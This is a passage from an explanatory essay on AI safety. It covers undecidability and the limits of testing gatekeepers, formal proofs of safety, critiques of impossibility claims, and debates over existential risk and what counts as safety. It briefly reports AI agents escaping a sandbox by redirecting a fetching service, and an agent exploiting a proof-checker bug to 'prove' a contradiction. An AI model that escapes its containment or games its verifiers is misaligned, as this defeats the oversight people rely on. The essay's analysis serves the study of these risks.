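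To see how common the difficult cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. But confidentiality tests of any length wrongly failed up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, because two runs of these programs published the same endless report at different speeds, so one run was always ahead.

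The results were very different when Pérez-Acle tested each of eight gatekeepers against a program designed to do the opposite of what that gatekeeper predicted. The only one that succeeded ran the program for the full time allowed. The other seven, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that tossed a coin, were wrong every time.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents, though random strings of instructions are a poor model of the software that people or AI agents write. It is less reassuring about agents that are trying to get past a barrier, as OpenAI's were in July 2026. They could succeed by exploiting an ordinary bug, without relying on Turing's theorem. A gatekeeper's record on harmless programs is little evidence of how it would handle such agents.

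### Proving that one program is safe

Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Kang and Kim explain how such a proof can cover infinitely many cases. The usual way is to find an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that is incompatible with the forbidden act.

For example, suppose a program asks the user for an even number, adds two to it again and again, and opens the vault if it ever reaches 1,001. Nobody can test every even number, and the program never stops. But the number starts even, adding two keeps it even, and 1,001 is odd, so the program will never open the vault, whatever even number the user enters. Engineers have used the same kind of reasoning on much larger software, including a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can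 run) and the core of an operating system.

Some safe programs have no proof of safety. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and some of these are statements that a program is safe. Even when a proof exists, nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that they can prove the system safe before using it, rather than build it first and look for a proof later. This advice suits the sandbox around an agent better than the agent itself, because people write a sandbox line by line, while training produces a neural network's millions or billions of numerical settings.

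A proof also leaves some residual risk. Kang and Kim find it in four places:

- **The verifier.** The software that checks the proof may have a bug. Lean, a widely used proof checker, needed several such repairs in 2026. An OpenAI agent had turned one of the bugs into two ways of "proving" a contradiction, from which any statement at all follows.
- **The theory.** The axioms behind the proof may contradict one another, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
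- **The definition of safety.** The program may obey the formal rule while the rule fails to capture what people meant by "safe".
- **The match between the model and the deployed system.** A proof describes a mathematical model of a program, but the real program runs on real machines. In July 2026 OpenAI treated one service as a channel for fetching software, but agents could also make it send requests elsewhere. A valid proof about the sandbox as OpenAI had modelled it would not have prevented the escape.

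Of these risks, an error in the definition or the model is the most worrying, because both are at least partly new for each system and no proof can show that they are right. A contradiction in the standard axioms would surprise everybody, since mathematicians have studied them for a century and every proof that uses them assumes they are consistent. Developers can also recheck a proof with a second verifier. Kang and Kim still think the exchange is a good one, and they seem right for software with a clear job. A proof leaves the developer with a few known assumptions to examine, whereas passing tests doesn't show where the next failure will come from.

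### Writing harm as a specification

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI around proofs of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Undecidability is not a strong objection to this proposal because it requires a proof about only one system at a time, and designers can choose a system that is easy to reason about.

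Finding proofs has also become easier since 2024. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems to produce the October manuscripts, many of which come with proofs that Lean can check. Proving a theorem about numbers differs from proving something about software, but in both cases an AI can propose proofs and a computer can reject the bad ones. The main difficulties left are the specification and the model of the world.

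Some dangers are easy to specify. "Never open a network connection to an address that is not on this list" is a precise rule. So is Khlaaf's rule for a self-driving car changing lanes, which limits how hard other road users may have to brake. But someone who understood driving had to notice the danger of forcing others to brake hard before anyone could write that rule. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives the contrasting example of an instruction not to manipulate people, which Yao thinks nobody could ever specify completely.

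For example, the developer of a medical assistant could prove that it never recommends more than the maximum listed dose of a drug. That proof would be useful, but the listed dose could still kill a patient with failing kidneys. To prove that nobody will die from following the assistant's advice, the developer would first have to solve the much harder problem of modeling every patient's body, what each patient leaves out when describing their symptoms, and what they do after reading the answer.

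Pérez-Acle's theorem shares the proposal's limitation, because it assumes that everyone already agrees on what the forbidden act is. In the paper, this act is "a specified event, not a model of harm". So an AI developer would still have to define harm even if Turing had been wrong and a perfect gatekeeper were possible.

### Claims that go further than the theorems

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of theorems about what AI or its designers cannot do. They concluded that logical limits rule out complete guarantees of security. That is true of a general method but not of every individual program, as the program with the even numbers shows. They also warned that some impossibility theorems have hidden assumptions that restrict their use, and this warning applies to several later papers.

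The most sweeping impossibility claim is probably in Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025). A universal approximator is a system, such as a neural network, that can imitate any continuous function to any desired accuracy if it is large enough. Yao claims to prove that every useful universal approximator contains catastrophic failures almost everywhere, which would make perfect alignment a "mathematical impossibility".

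This argument depends mostly on its definition of "catastrophe". Many neural networks compute a function made of flat pieces that meet at edges, like the faces of a cut diamond. Yao counts any input close to an edge as a potential catastrophe, so larger networks, which have more edges, have more potential catastrophes. For a network of 100 artificial neurons with two inputs, Yao calculates that over 40% of possible inputs are "catastrophically unstable".

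But an edge is only a place where the output starts to change at a different rate, which need not harm anyone. Suppose a network controls a small heater, and a final step limits its output to between 0 and 100 watts. If 100 watts cannot overheat the room, neither can the network, however many edges it has. A network that prescribes the same lethal dose to every patient has no edges, so it would count as perfectly safe. In one example, Yao's formula also sets the largest safe network at about 0.00003 of a neuron or parameter, so it would classify even a single neuron as unsafe.

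Adversarial examples are better evidence for Yao's claim. These are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to cause a network to make large mistakes. Researchers can find them for many networks, which is a good reason to distrust a clean test record. But this does not show that every useful system must have adversarial examples that lead to disaster.

*The Alignment Trap*, which Yao wrote a few months earlier, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It claims that safe networks have zero volume among all possible networks, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, so training will almost certainly miss them. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. This may be true of a network that only just meets the safety threshold, but not of one with some margin. To extend the result to looser thresholds, Yao treats the networks that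 meet a loose threshold as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. The paper's own simulation also counts against the claim, because 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met its safety threshold, whereas a set with zero volume should have produced none.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a subtler mistake. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, beyond some level, no fixed theory can prove that an AI's behaviour both follows a policy and is more complex than that level. Hasan infers from this that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above any given level of complexity. But a verifier only has to show that the behaviour follows the policy. If the policy is a speed limit, the verifier can check a car's recorded speeds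 without knowing how complex the record is.

A more serious difficulty concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no general method can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certification. The theorem looks sound, but a developer could require a new proof of safety before each change and block any change that lacks one. The system would then miss some harmless improvements, which is the same drawback that a gatekeeper accepts by using a list. That drawback could be serious for a developer racing against competitors.

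### Impossible and merely expensive

The arguments from Turing and Rice would hold even if computers were infinitely fast. Other papers accept that a method for checking safety exists but argue that it would take too long, usually by showing that the problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right evidence, and in coNP if it can do the same for a "no". The "complete" problems are the hardest in each class, and most computer scientists believe no fast method solves every case of them.

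In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao shows that checking safety can be coNP-complete. Given a logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build an AI that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The AI is safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. With 100 variables, a computer that tried a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years, though cleverer methods can often avoid trying them all. This part of the paper is much stronger than the argument about volume.

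Other results support the same conclusion. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) proves a similar result for an AI that has to find a consistent interpretation of its own rules. It infers that a system that responds quickly to complicated rules cannot be checking them completely. That suspicion is reasonable for the hardest cases, but a quick response to an easy case is very weak evidence of incomplete checking.

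A recent discovery about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, might seem to threaten these arguments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, found by one of the company's models and checked in Lean.

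The completeness results do not depend on this hypothesis. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing that every other problem in NP can be translated into it, and the translation still works if somebody finds a faster way to solve them all. The belief that these problems are hard would be wrong if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP. Pérez-Acle's result about time limits doesn't depend on the hypothesis either, since it uses the same trick of doing the opposite of a prediction.

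Arguments that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) have lost their support, but for now this has no practical effect on checking AI systems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new method is no better than trying every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Yao makes another argument, based on cryptography, that does not rely on the hypothesis about 3-SAT. Yao describes an AI with a hidden flaw that depends on a secret key, and claims that finding an input that triggers the flaw would take exponential time. The argument fails because about half of all inputs trigger the flaw in Yao's construction, so a tester who tried ten inputs at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding one.

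Yao expects the objection that the hardest cases may be rare, and replies that a capable AI will seek out the rare inputs that lead to disaster. This is a good reason to care about the worst input to a given system, but the completeness results are about the systems that are hardest to check, and a developer can choose to build a different one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Choosing a system that is easy to check may mean giving up some abilities, and how much is lost depends on the task. The loss might be small for a program that controls a heater, but large for a general assistant that has to handle whatever its users ask.

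## Whether unavoidable failure makes safety a mistaken goal

Some chance of disaster from a very capable AI system will probably remain, however carefully developers work. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that any chance is too much when a single failure could end humanity. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse. If either argument is right, people who try to make powerful AI safer may be wasting their effort or doing harm.

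### Safer but never completely safe

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People can make advanced AI safer, but never 100% safe.
2. Where a failure could end humanity, anything less than 100% is insufficient.
3. So nobody can make advanced AI safe enough.

The claim that AI can never be 100% safe applies to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "fully controllable, explainable and safe". The reason for studying the hardest case is that a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. But even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people might still be able to control many less powerful systems.

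Yampolskiy supports the claim that safe AI is impossible partly with theorems about what computers cannot decide. These theorems rule out a general method for proving systems safe, but not a proof that a particular system is safe. He also argues that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending money on it. That may be good practice, but the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable is weak evidence that it isn't. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's answer that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

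Most people could still grant that advanced AI will never be 100% safe, since very little else is. The argument depends much more on the claim that anything less is not enough. Yampolskiy writes that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is true of the outcome, because humanity either survives or doesn't, but the probability of survival can still improve. Someone forced to play Russian roulette would much rather have one bullet in 600 chambers than one in six. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, whether from 50% to 49% or from 2% to 1%.

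Like the Delaney Clause, a limit of zero risk ignores the risks of the alternatives. Without advanced AI, humanity could still die out in a pandemic or a nuclear war. Yampolskiy's claim is more plausible if "insufficient" means that the remaining risk is too high to go ahead. But then it is a claim about how much risk is acceptable, and has to be supported with numbers.

### A small chance every year

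If AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity in any given year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 23,000. Any constant yearly chance, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run. This argument is probably the best support for Yampolskiy's claim.

The result is very different if the chance falls. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on, which levels off at about 98%. Most of the danger comes in the first few years.

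Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving N years is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). If every yearly chance is below one, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. When p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the chance of survival is close to e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)), which is zero only if the sum is infinite.

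| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | Sum of all the yearly chances | Survival after 100 years | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | Infinite | 37% | 0% |
| Falls by a hundredth of itself each year | 1 | 53% | 37% |
| Falls by a tenth of itself each year | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| Halves each year | 0.02 | 98% | 98% |
| Is 1% divided by the number of the year | Infinite | 95% | 0% |

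Even a slow decline in risk makes a large difference. If the annual risk of extinction starts at 1% and falls by a hundredth of itself each year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving forever, the same as its chance of surviving a single century at a constant 1%.

"Certain in the long run" can also mean very little. If the chance of catastrophe in each year is 1% divided by the number of the year, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance of survival takes nearly 10^30 years to fall to one half, far longer than the universe's age of about 14 billion years.

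So a risk that never disappears doesn't make catastrophe inevitable, but the risk has to be very small. If a government wants humanity to have a 99% chance of surviving AI, the yearly chances of catastrophe can add up to only about 1% over all time. A single year at 1% would use up that whole allowance. Even to have a 99% chance of getting through just the next century, the government would have to keep the risk to about one in 10,000 a year.

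The chance also won't fall by itself. It might fall if developers learned from their mistakes faster than they created new dangers, or if most of the danger came from one transition that humanity survived. But it might rise as AI becomes more capable and more groups learn to build it. To conclude "never safe enough" from "never 100% safe", Yampolskiy needs a reason to think that people can't reduce the chance fast enough.

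### Landry's argument that control must fail

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, offers such a reason. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* summarises the argument for general readers. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks.) It concerns machines that no longer need people to maintain them, and goes roughly like this:

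1. Such machines would have to make their own replacement parts.
2. The parts would vary. Those whose side effects led to the making of more parts like them would become more common, even if nobody intended this.
3. The conditions that suit machines differ from those that suit people. Making computer chips, for example, takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
4. Over time, the machines would therefore change their surroundings in ways that people could not survive.
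5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.

The argument resembles one from natural selection and doesn't assume that the AI wants anybody dead. If it is right, aligning the first machines with human values would only delay human extinction. In terms of the arithmetic above, Landry thinks the yearly chances can never have a finite sum.

A reader commenting on *What if alignment is not enough*, another essay about the argument, agreed that everything depends on the last step but found that step plausible, not proved. The reader wrote that everything possible will happen in infinite time, so the more relevant question is whether the failure would happen before the heat death of the universe. The reader added that for it to happen much sooner, a superintelligence would have to be too incompetent to notice the changes and correct them.

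Landry's supporters reply that error correction works on stored data, while these side effects happen in the physical world, where nobody can track all of them. That is a fair point about perfect control, but people already limit the heat and chemicals that factories release without tracking every molecule. The last step compares the control that people would need with the most that any system could have, so a proof would have to put bounds on both. Even a successful proof would not cover AI that depends on people for its chips and electricity.

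### What pessimists recommend

People who expect safety measures to fail still disagree about what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls in *The Problem* (2025) for a worldwide halt to building superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon, though many other experts give much lower figures. MIRI expects that a safe way to build superintelligence exists in principle, but that finding it could take several generations of researchers.

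MIRI has been pessimistic for years. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Kraus (2025) recalls a post from 1 April 2022 that announced, ostensibly as a joke, a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity".

The case for a halt doesn't need a figure as high as 90%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

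Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many. Inspectors would monitor AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean losing some useful AI, some risk of authoritarian rule and the end of the United States' lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

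A second option is to build only limited AI. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Peter Kuhn asks readers to take seriously the possibility that AGI is inherently unsafe and that nobody should ever develop it. Kuhn compares AI to fire. People could not build safety into fire itself, so they made it safe by working out where to use it for narrow tasks without burning the house down.

Kuhn worries that people can't know whether an AI's values match their own unless they can predict something about what it will do. In a longer essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can predict with certainty what a highly intelligent system will do. If a fairly simple method could, the system could apply that method to itself and know its decision before weighing the reasons, which they think is impossible. They concede that this doesn't rule out merely probabilistic predictions. A person can,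 for example, be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through. Their argument therefore counts against absolute safety but not, by itself, against relative safety. They want any probabilistic method to have a proven error margin, a much stricter requirement than most engineers have to meet. They also say their argument should not discourage safety research.

Even if some developers build only limited AI, others may build AI without those limits. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sponge is very safe, but that making one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. So a policy of limited AI would probably need much the same enforcement as MIRI's halt. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also recognize that governments would have to tell dangerous research from harmless research and suppress it, perhaps by limiting the power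 of personal computers or by surveillance. They admit that none of the options sounds appealing.

The third option is to accept the risk, as developers do in practice when they go ahead. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. They also cite Elon Musk, who has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Each developer may want everyone to stop but see little point in stopping alone. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it "plainly mad" to risk extinction for a vague idea of progress.

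There can be better reasons for accepting a risk, such as a belief that the alternatives are worse. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out some pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A system just inside this limit could kill 500 million people in expectation, and no regulator would call that safe. He would accept this much risk because he thinks present methods are almost certain to kill everyone. He also expects that anyone who got the chance below 50% could get it below 5% with only slightly more effort.

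Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky both expect disaster, but they set very different standards for success. Yampolskiy considers even a 1% chance of extinction a failure. Yudkowsky would count any survivors as success, and says that every difficulty could in principle be overcome. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he thinks they have to succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone.

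Neither view makes AI safety a mistaken policy aim. If no developer can make a superintelligence safe enough, a government that cares about safety has a strong reason to prevent anyone from building one. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reply to developers who think a safer system must be safe enough to release. It doesn't show that making systems safer is pointless, especially if governments fail to stop those developers.

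### A climber who is certain to fall

An argument that safety measures do harm would be more damaging. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make one in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), starting with the example of a rock climber. She is four feet above the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that she will eventually fall. The chalk won't prevent this, but it will let her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

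The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By "failure" they mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

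It follows that people shouldn't introduce the measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

Safety measures that make a failure more harmful can still reduce expected harm if they make failure sufficiently less likely. Suppose that the measures reduce the chance of failure from 1 to q but multiply the harm by k, because the system is more powerful when it fails. This multiplies expected harm by q × k, so the measures help only if q × k is below 1. If they halve the chance of failure but triple the harm, expected harm rises by half. If they cut the chance to one in ten and triple the harm, expected harm falls by 70%. Cappelen and colleagues assume that failure is certain even with the measures (q = 1), so any increase in harm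 makes the measures a mistake.

The measures could make a failure far more harmful. If a failure would kill 10,000 people without the measures but all eight billion people with them, k is 800,000, and the measures would have to reduce the chance of failure to below one in 800,000.

But k should include only the extra harm that results from the measures. If developers would build equally powerful systems anyway, k is 1 and any reduction in the chance of failure helps. The climber, by contrast, can't get much higher without chalk. Some safety work probably does resemble chalk. Customers won't buy an assistant that often ignores instructions, so a method that makes it follow them also brings in money for building the next one. But companies don't always seem to wait for safety. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI resumed testing its agents before the people in charge understood the warning signs.

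The fourth premise also limits what the argument can show. Cappelen and colleagues oppose certain measures because they expect those measures to increase harm, so they are relying on the aim of reducing harm, which is the aim of relative safety. If they are right, people who share that aim have been choosing the wrong measures, and counting prevented accidents is a poor way to judge success.

### Staying ahead of the danger

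Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist denies that failure is certain. It isn't enough to expect fewer accidents, because on their account fewer accidents mean a later and worse first disaster. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch, and this limits how reliable it can get.
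- **The perfection barrier.** Near-perfect safety takes very fine control, while causing damage takes almost none. Hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** If developers use AI's growing power to improve safety, the same power can also do harm. Even if the two stay balanced on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens the worse it will be.

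These are serious difficulties, but they don't make failure certain on a timescale that matters. Suppose human error keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe from ever falling below one in a million. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run, but at that level humanity would have a 99% chance of avoiding it for the next 10,000 years.

The point about fluctuations depends on safety and danger being evenly matched. Suppose that safety starts ten steps ahead of danger, and each year its lead grows or shrinks by one step. If growth and shrinkage are equally likely, danger is certain to catch up eventually. But if the lead has a 60% chance of growing each year, the chance that danger ever catches up is (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 1.7%. Optimists therefore have to show that safety has a lasting advantage, though not that it is perfect, and general confidence in human ingenuity isn't enough to show this.

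Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that the possible harm may have no limit. If it doubled every year, keeping the total expected harm finite would be extremely demanding, because the yearly chance of failure would have to fall by more than half each year. But they accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. They mention enslavement and endless torture as worse possibilities than extinction, so extinction may not be the maximum. If harm does stop growing, making failure less likely no longer has the drawback they describe.

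### Nets and handles

Someone who favours mitigation accepts that the climber will fall and puts a net beneath her. For AI, this means limiting the damage from failures. In the algebra above, mitigation lowers k, so it can help even if failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to mitigation in ordinary cases. If an AI system is going to infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow, people should certainly develop an antiviral drug.

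They doubt that mitigation could prevent the worst disasters, because it also depends on fallible people and because undoing damage is often harder than causing it. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond with a stone, but removing the ripple would take extraordinary precision. Some harms, such as death, can't be undone.

They also argue that mitigation can raise expected harm by changing when failures happen, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the number of years until it happens, so a failure in year ten causes 100 units of harm. If mitigation makes failure equally likely in year five or year fifteen, the average date is still year ten, but the expected harm is (25 + 225)/2, or 125 units. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how much the mitigation reduces the harm of each failure. If it halves that harm, the expected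 harm is 62.5 units, less than the 100 units without mitigation, so the mitigation is worthwhile.

At the end of their discussion, Cappelen and colleagues make their most important concession, which is that handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea" for the climber. The handles make a fall less likely, and she can grab them to slow herself if she does fall. She may climb higher because of them, but the expected injury could still be less severe. So the argument doesn't apply to every measure that lets AI become more powerful. A shutdown system that works equally well on stronger models might be like the handles, while a filter that stops minor embarrassments but fails against serious attacks is more like chalk.

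### What happens after the first failure

Judging safety measures by the first failure, as the argument does, can be misleading. Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for replies based on everything that happens before and after that failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. The village is obviously worth saving, even though the first attack then hits the town and is fifteen times worse, because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

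They reply that nobody is certain that AI will destroy everything later, and that a small disaster might help prevent a larger one. If the village's destruction led the town to protect itself, saving the village could lead to more deaths. Counting only lives, saving 2,000 people is a mistake if it raises the town's chance of destruction by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 6.7 percentage points. A good case against a safety measure would need an estimate like this and some evidence for it.

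Cappelen and colleagues imagine another kind of holist, who supports safety measures because a worse first failure would teach people more. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. This answer overlooks the holist's view that one climb can change the next. But the hope of learning from failure can also support the opposite policy of letting small failures happen while AI is still weak. That policy would be hard to justify to the victims, and small failures don't always teach much, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack show. Developers can also learn from deliberate tests, which don't expose the public as long as they stay contained.

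Holists may also say that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They are right that nobody can assume this, but their own argument also depends on some estimate of the benefits. A safety measure that delayed an unavoidable disaster by a century would give people a hundred more years of life, which should count for something even if the disaster were then somewhat worse.

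### Stopping the climb

One reader of a forum post about the paper accepted the criticism and thought it applied to alignment methods the reader had proposed, but added that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising methods. That counts against the idea that safety work lets them climb. Another reader objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, which is to pause or halt development. A halt is meant to stop the climber from going any higher, so it isn't like giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues do mention that their argument might lead to a ban on some AI research, so they may not disagree very much with the people they criticise.

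Two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, developed the pessimistic case with Simon Goldstein in a later paper, "AI Survival Stories". Their premises are that AI will keep improving until it is extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They examine four ways people might survive. In two, something prevents AI from becoming so powerful. In the others, people align it or keep it under control. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes this approach, because most writers start by assuming that humanity will survive and then ask what could go wrong.

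Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that alignment could plausibly save humanity, and notes that the paper considers risk over the next few thousand years. Survival looks much harder over such a long period. A 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years at a constant risk requires a yearly chance of catastrophe below about one in 28,000. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that, among other difficulties, AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. But a method that fails over thousands of years could still be well worth having for the next fifty, particularly if people used the time to find a better one.

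Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, defend bans for a similar reason, including temporary bans that could give researchers time to work on alignment and control methods. If those methods became reliable, they would be much better than a permanent ban. A temporary ban lowers the chance of failure without letting AI become more powerful first, so it should pass the test that q × k is below 1. It might not pass if chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban and developers then used all the improvements at once. This is one reason to restrict some research as well as large training runs, as the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would do.

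## Which harms count as safety problems

The arguments for halting AI development are mostly about catastrophes. But AI also harms people on a smaller scale, for example when a program that screens job applications marks down women, or when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to self-harm. Whether these count as safety problems affects which research gets money and which experts governments consult.

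AI safety researchers, who focus on extreme risks, and AI ethics researchers, who study present harms, have argued for years about which harms count as safety problems. Roytburg and Miller describe each side's main complaint about the other. Ethics researchers make the "distraction argument", which says that worrying about unlikely disasters takes talent, money and attention away from present harms and makes marginalised people wait for justice until somebody has dealt with speculative risks. Safety researchers make the "scoping argument", which says that ethics researchers ask for goals like "justice" or "inclusivity" that are too vague to tell an engineer what to change. Both complaints are sometimes fair, but neither settles what counts as a safety problem, because a harm can be serious even if nobody knows how to write it into code, and an unlikely disaster can still be worth spending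 some money to prevent.

The two groups seldom work together. In Roytburg and Miller's network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the groups. But the separation is only partial, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model grade about 3,500 papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without really taking up its arguments, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 tried to discredit the other side. The paper describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the grading can't show whether it was deliberate,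 since a paper on detecting unusual inputs may have no reason to mention fairness.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three accounts of AI safety as a research field:

- On the broad view, which they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI.
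- On the catastrophic view, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems.
- On the engineering view, a project belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

They think many researchers would agree with the broad view if asked, but act as if one of the narrower views were true. They cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defined the field by "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" but added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks. Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed building AI around safety proofs, described "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or a risk of its permanent disempowerment.

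The engineering view restricts which methods count as safety work but doesn't specify which harms engineers should look for. It leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license powerful models, because neither uses an engineer's tools. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that people who assess frontier models have not agreed on which harms to consider. Some consider any catastrophic harm, while others are mainly concerned with models that scheme against their developers.

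### Choosing a concept by its purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than how people use the phrase. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they redefined "planet" and left out Pluto.

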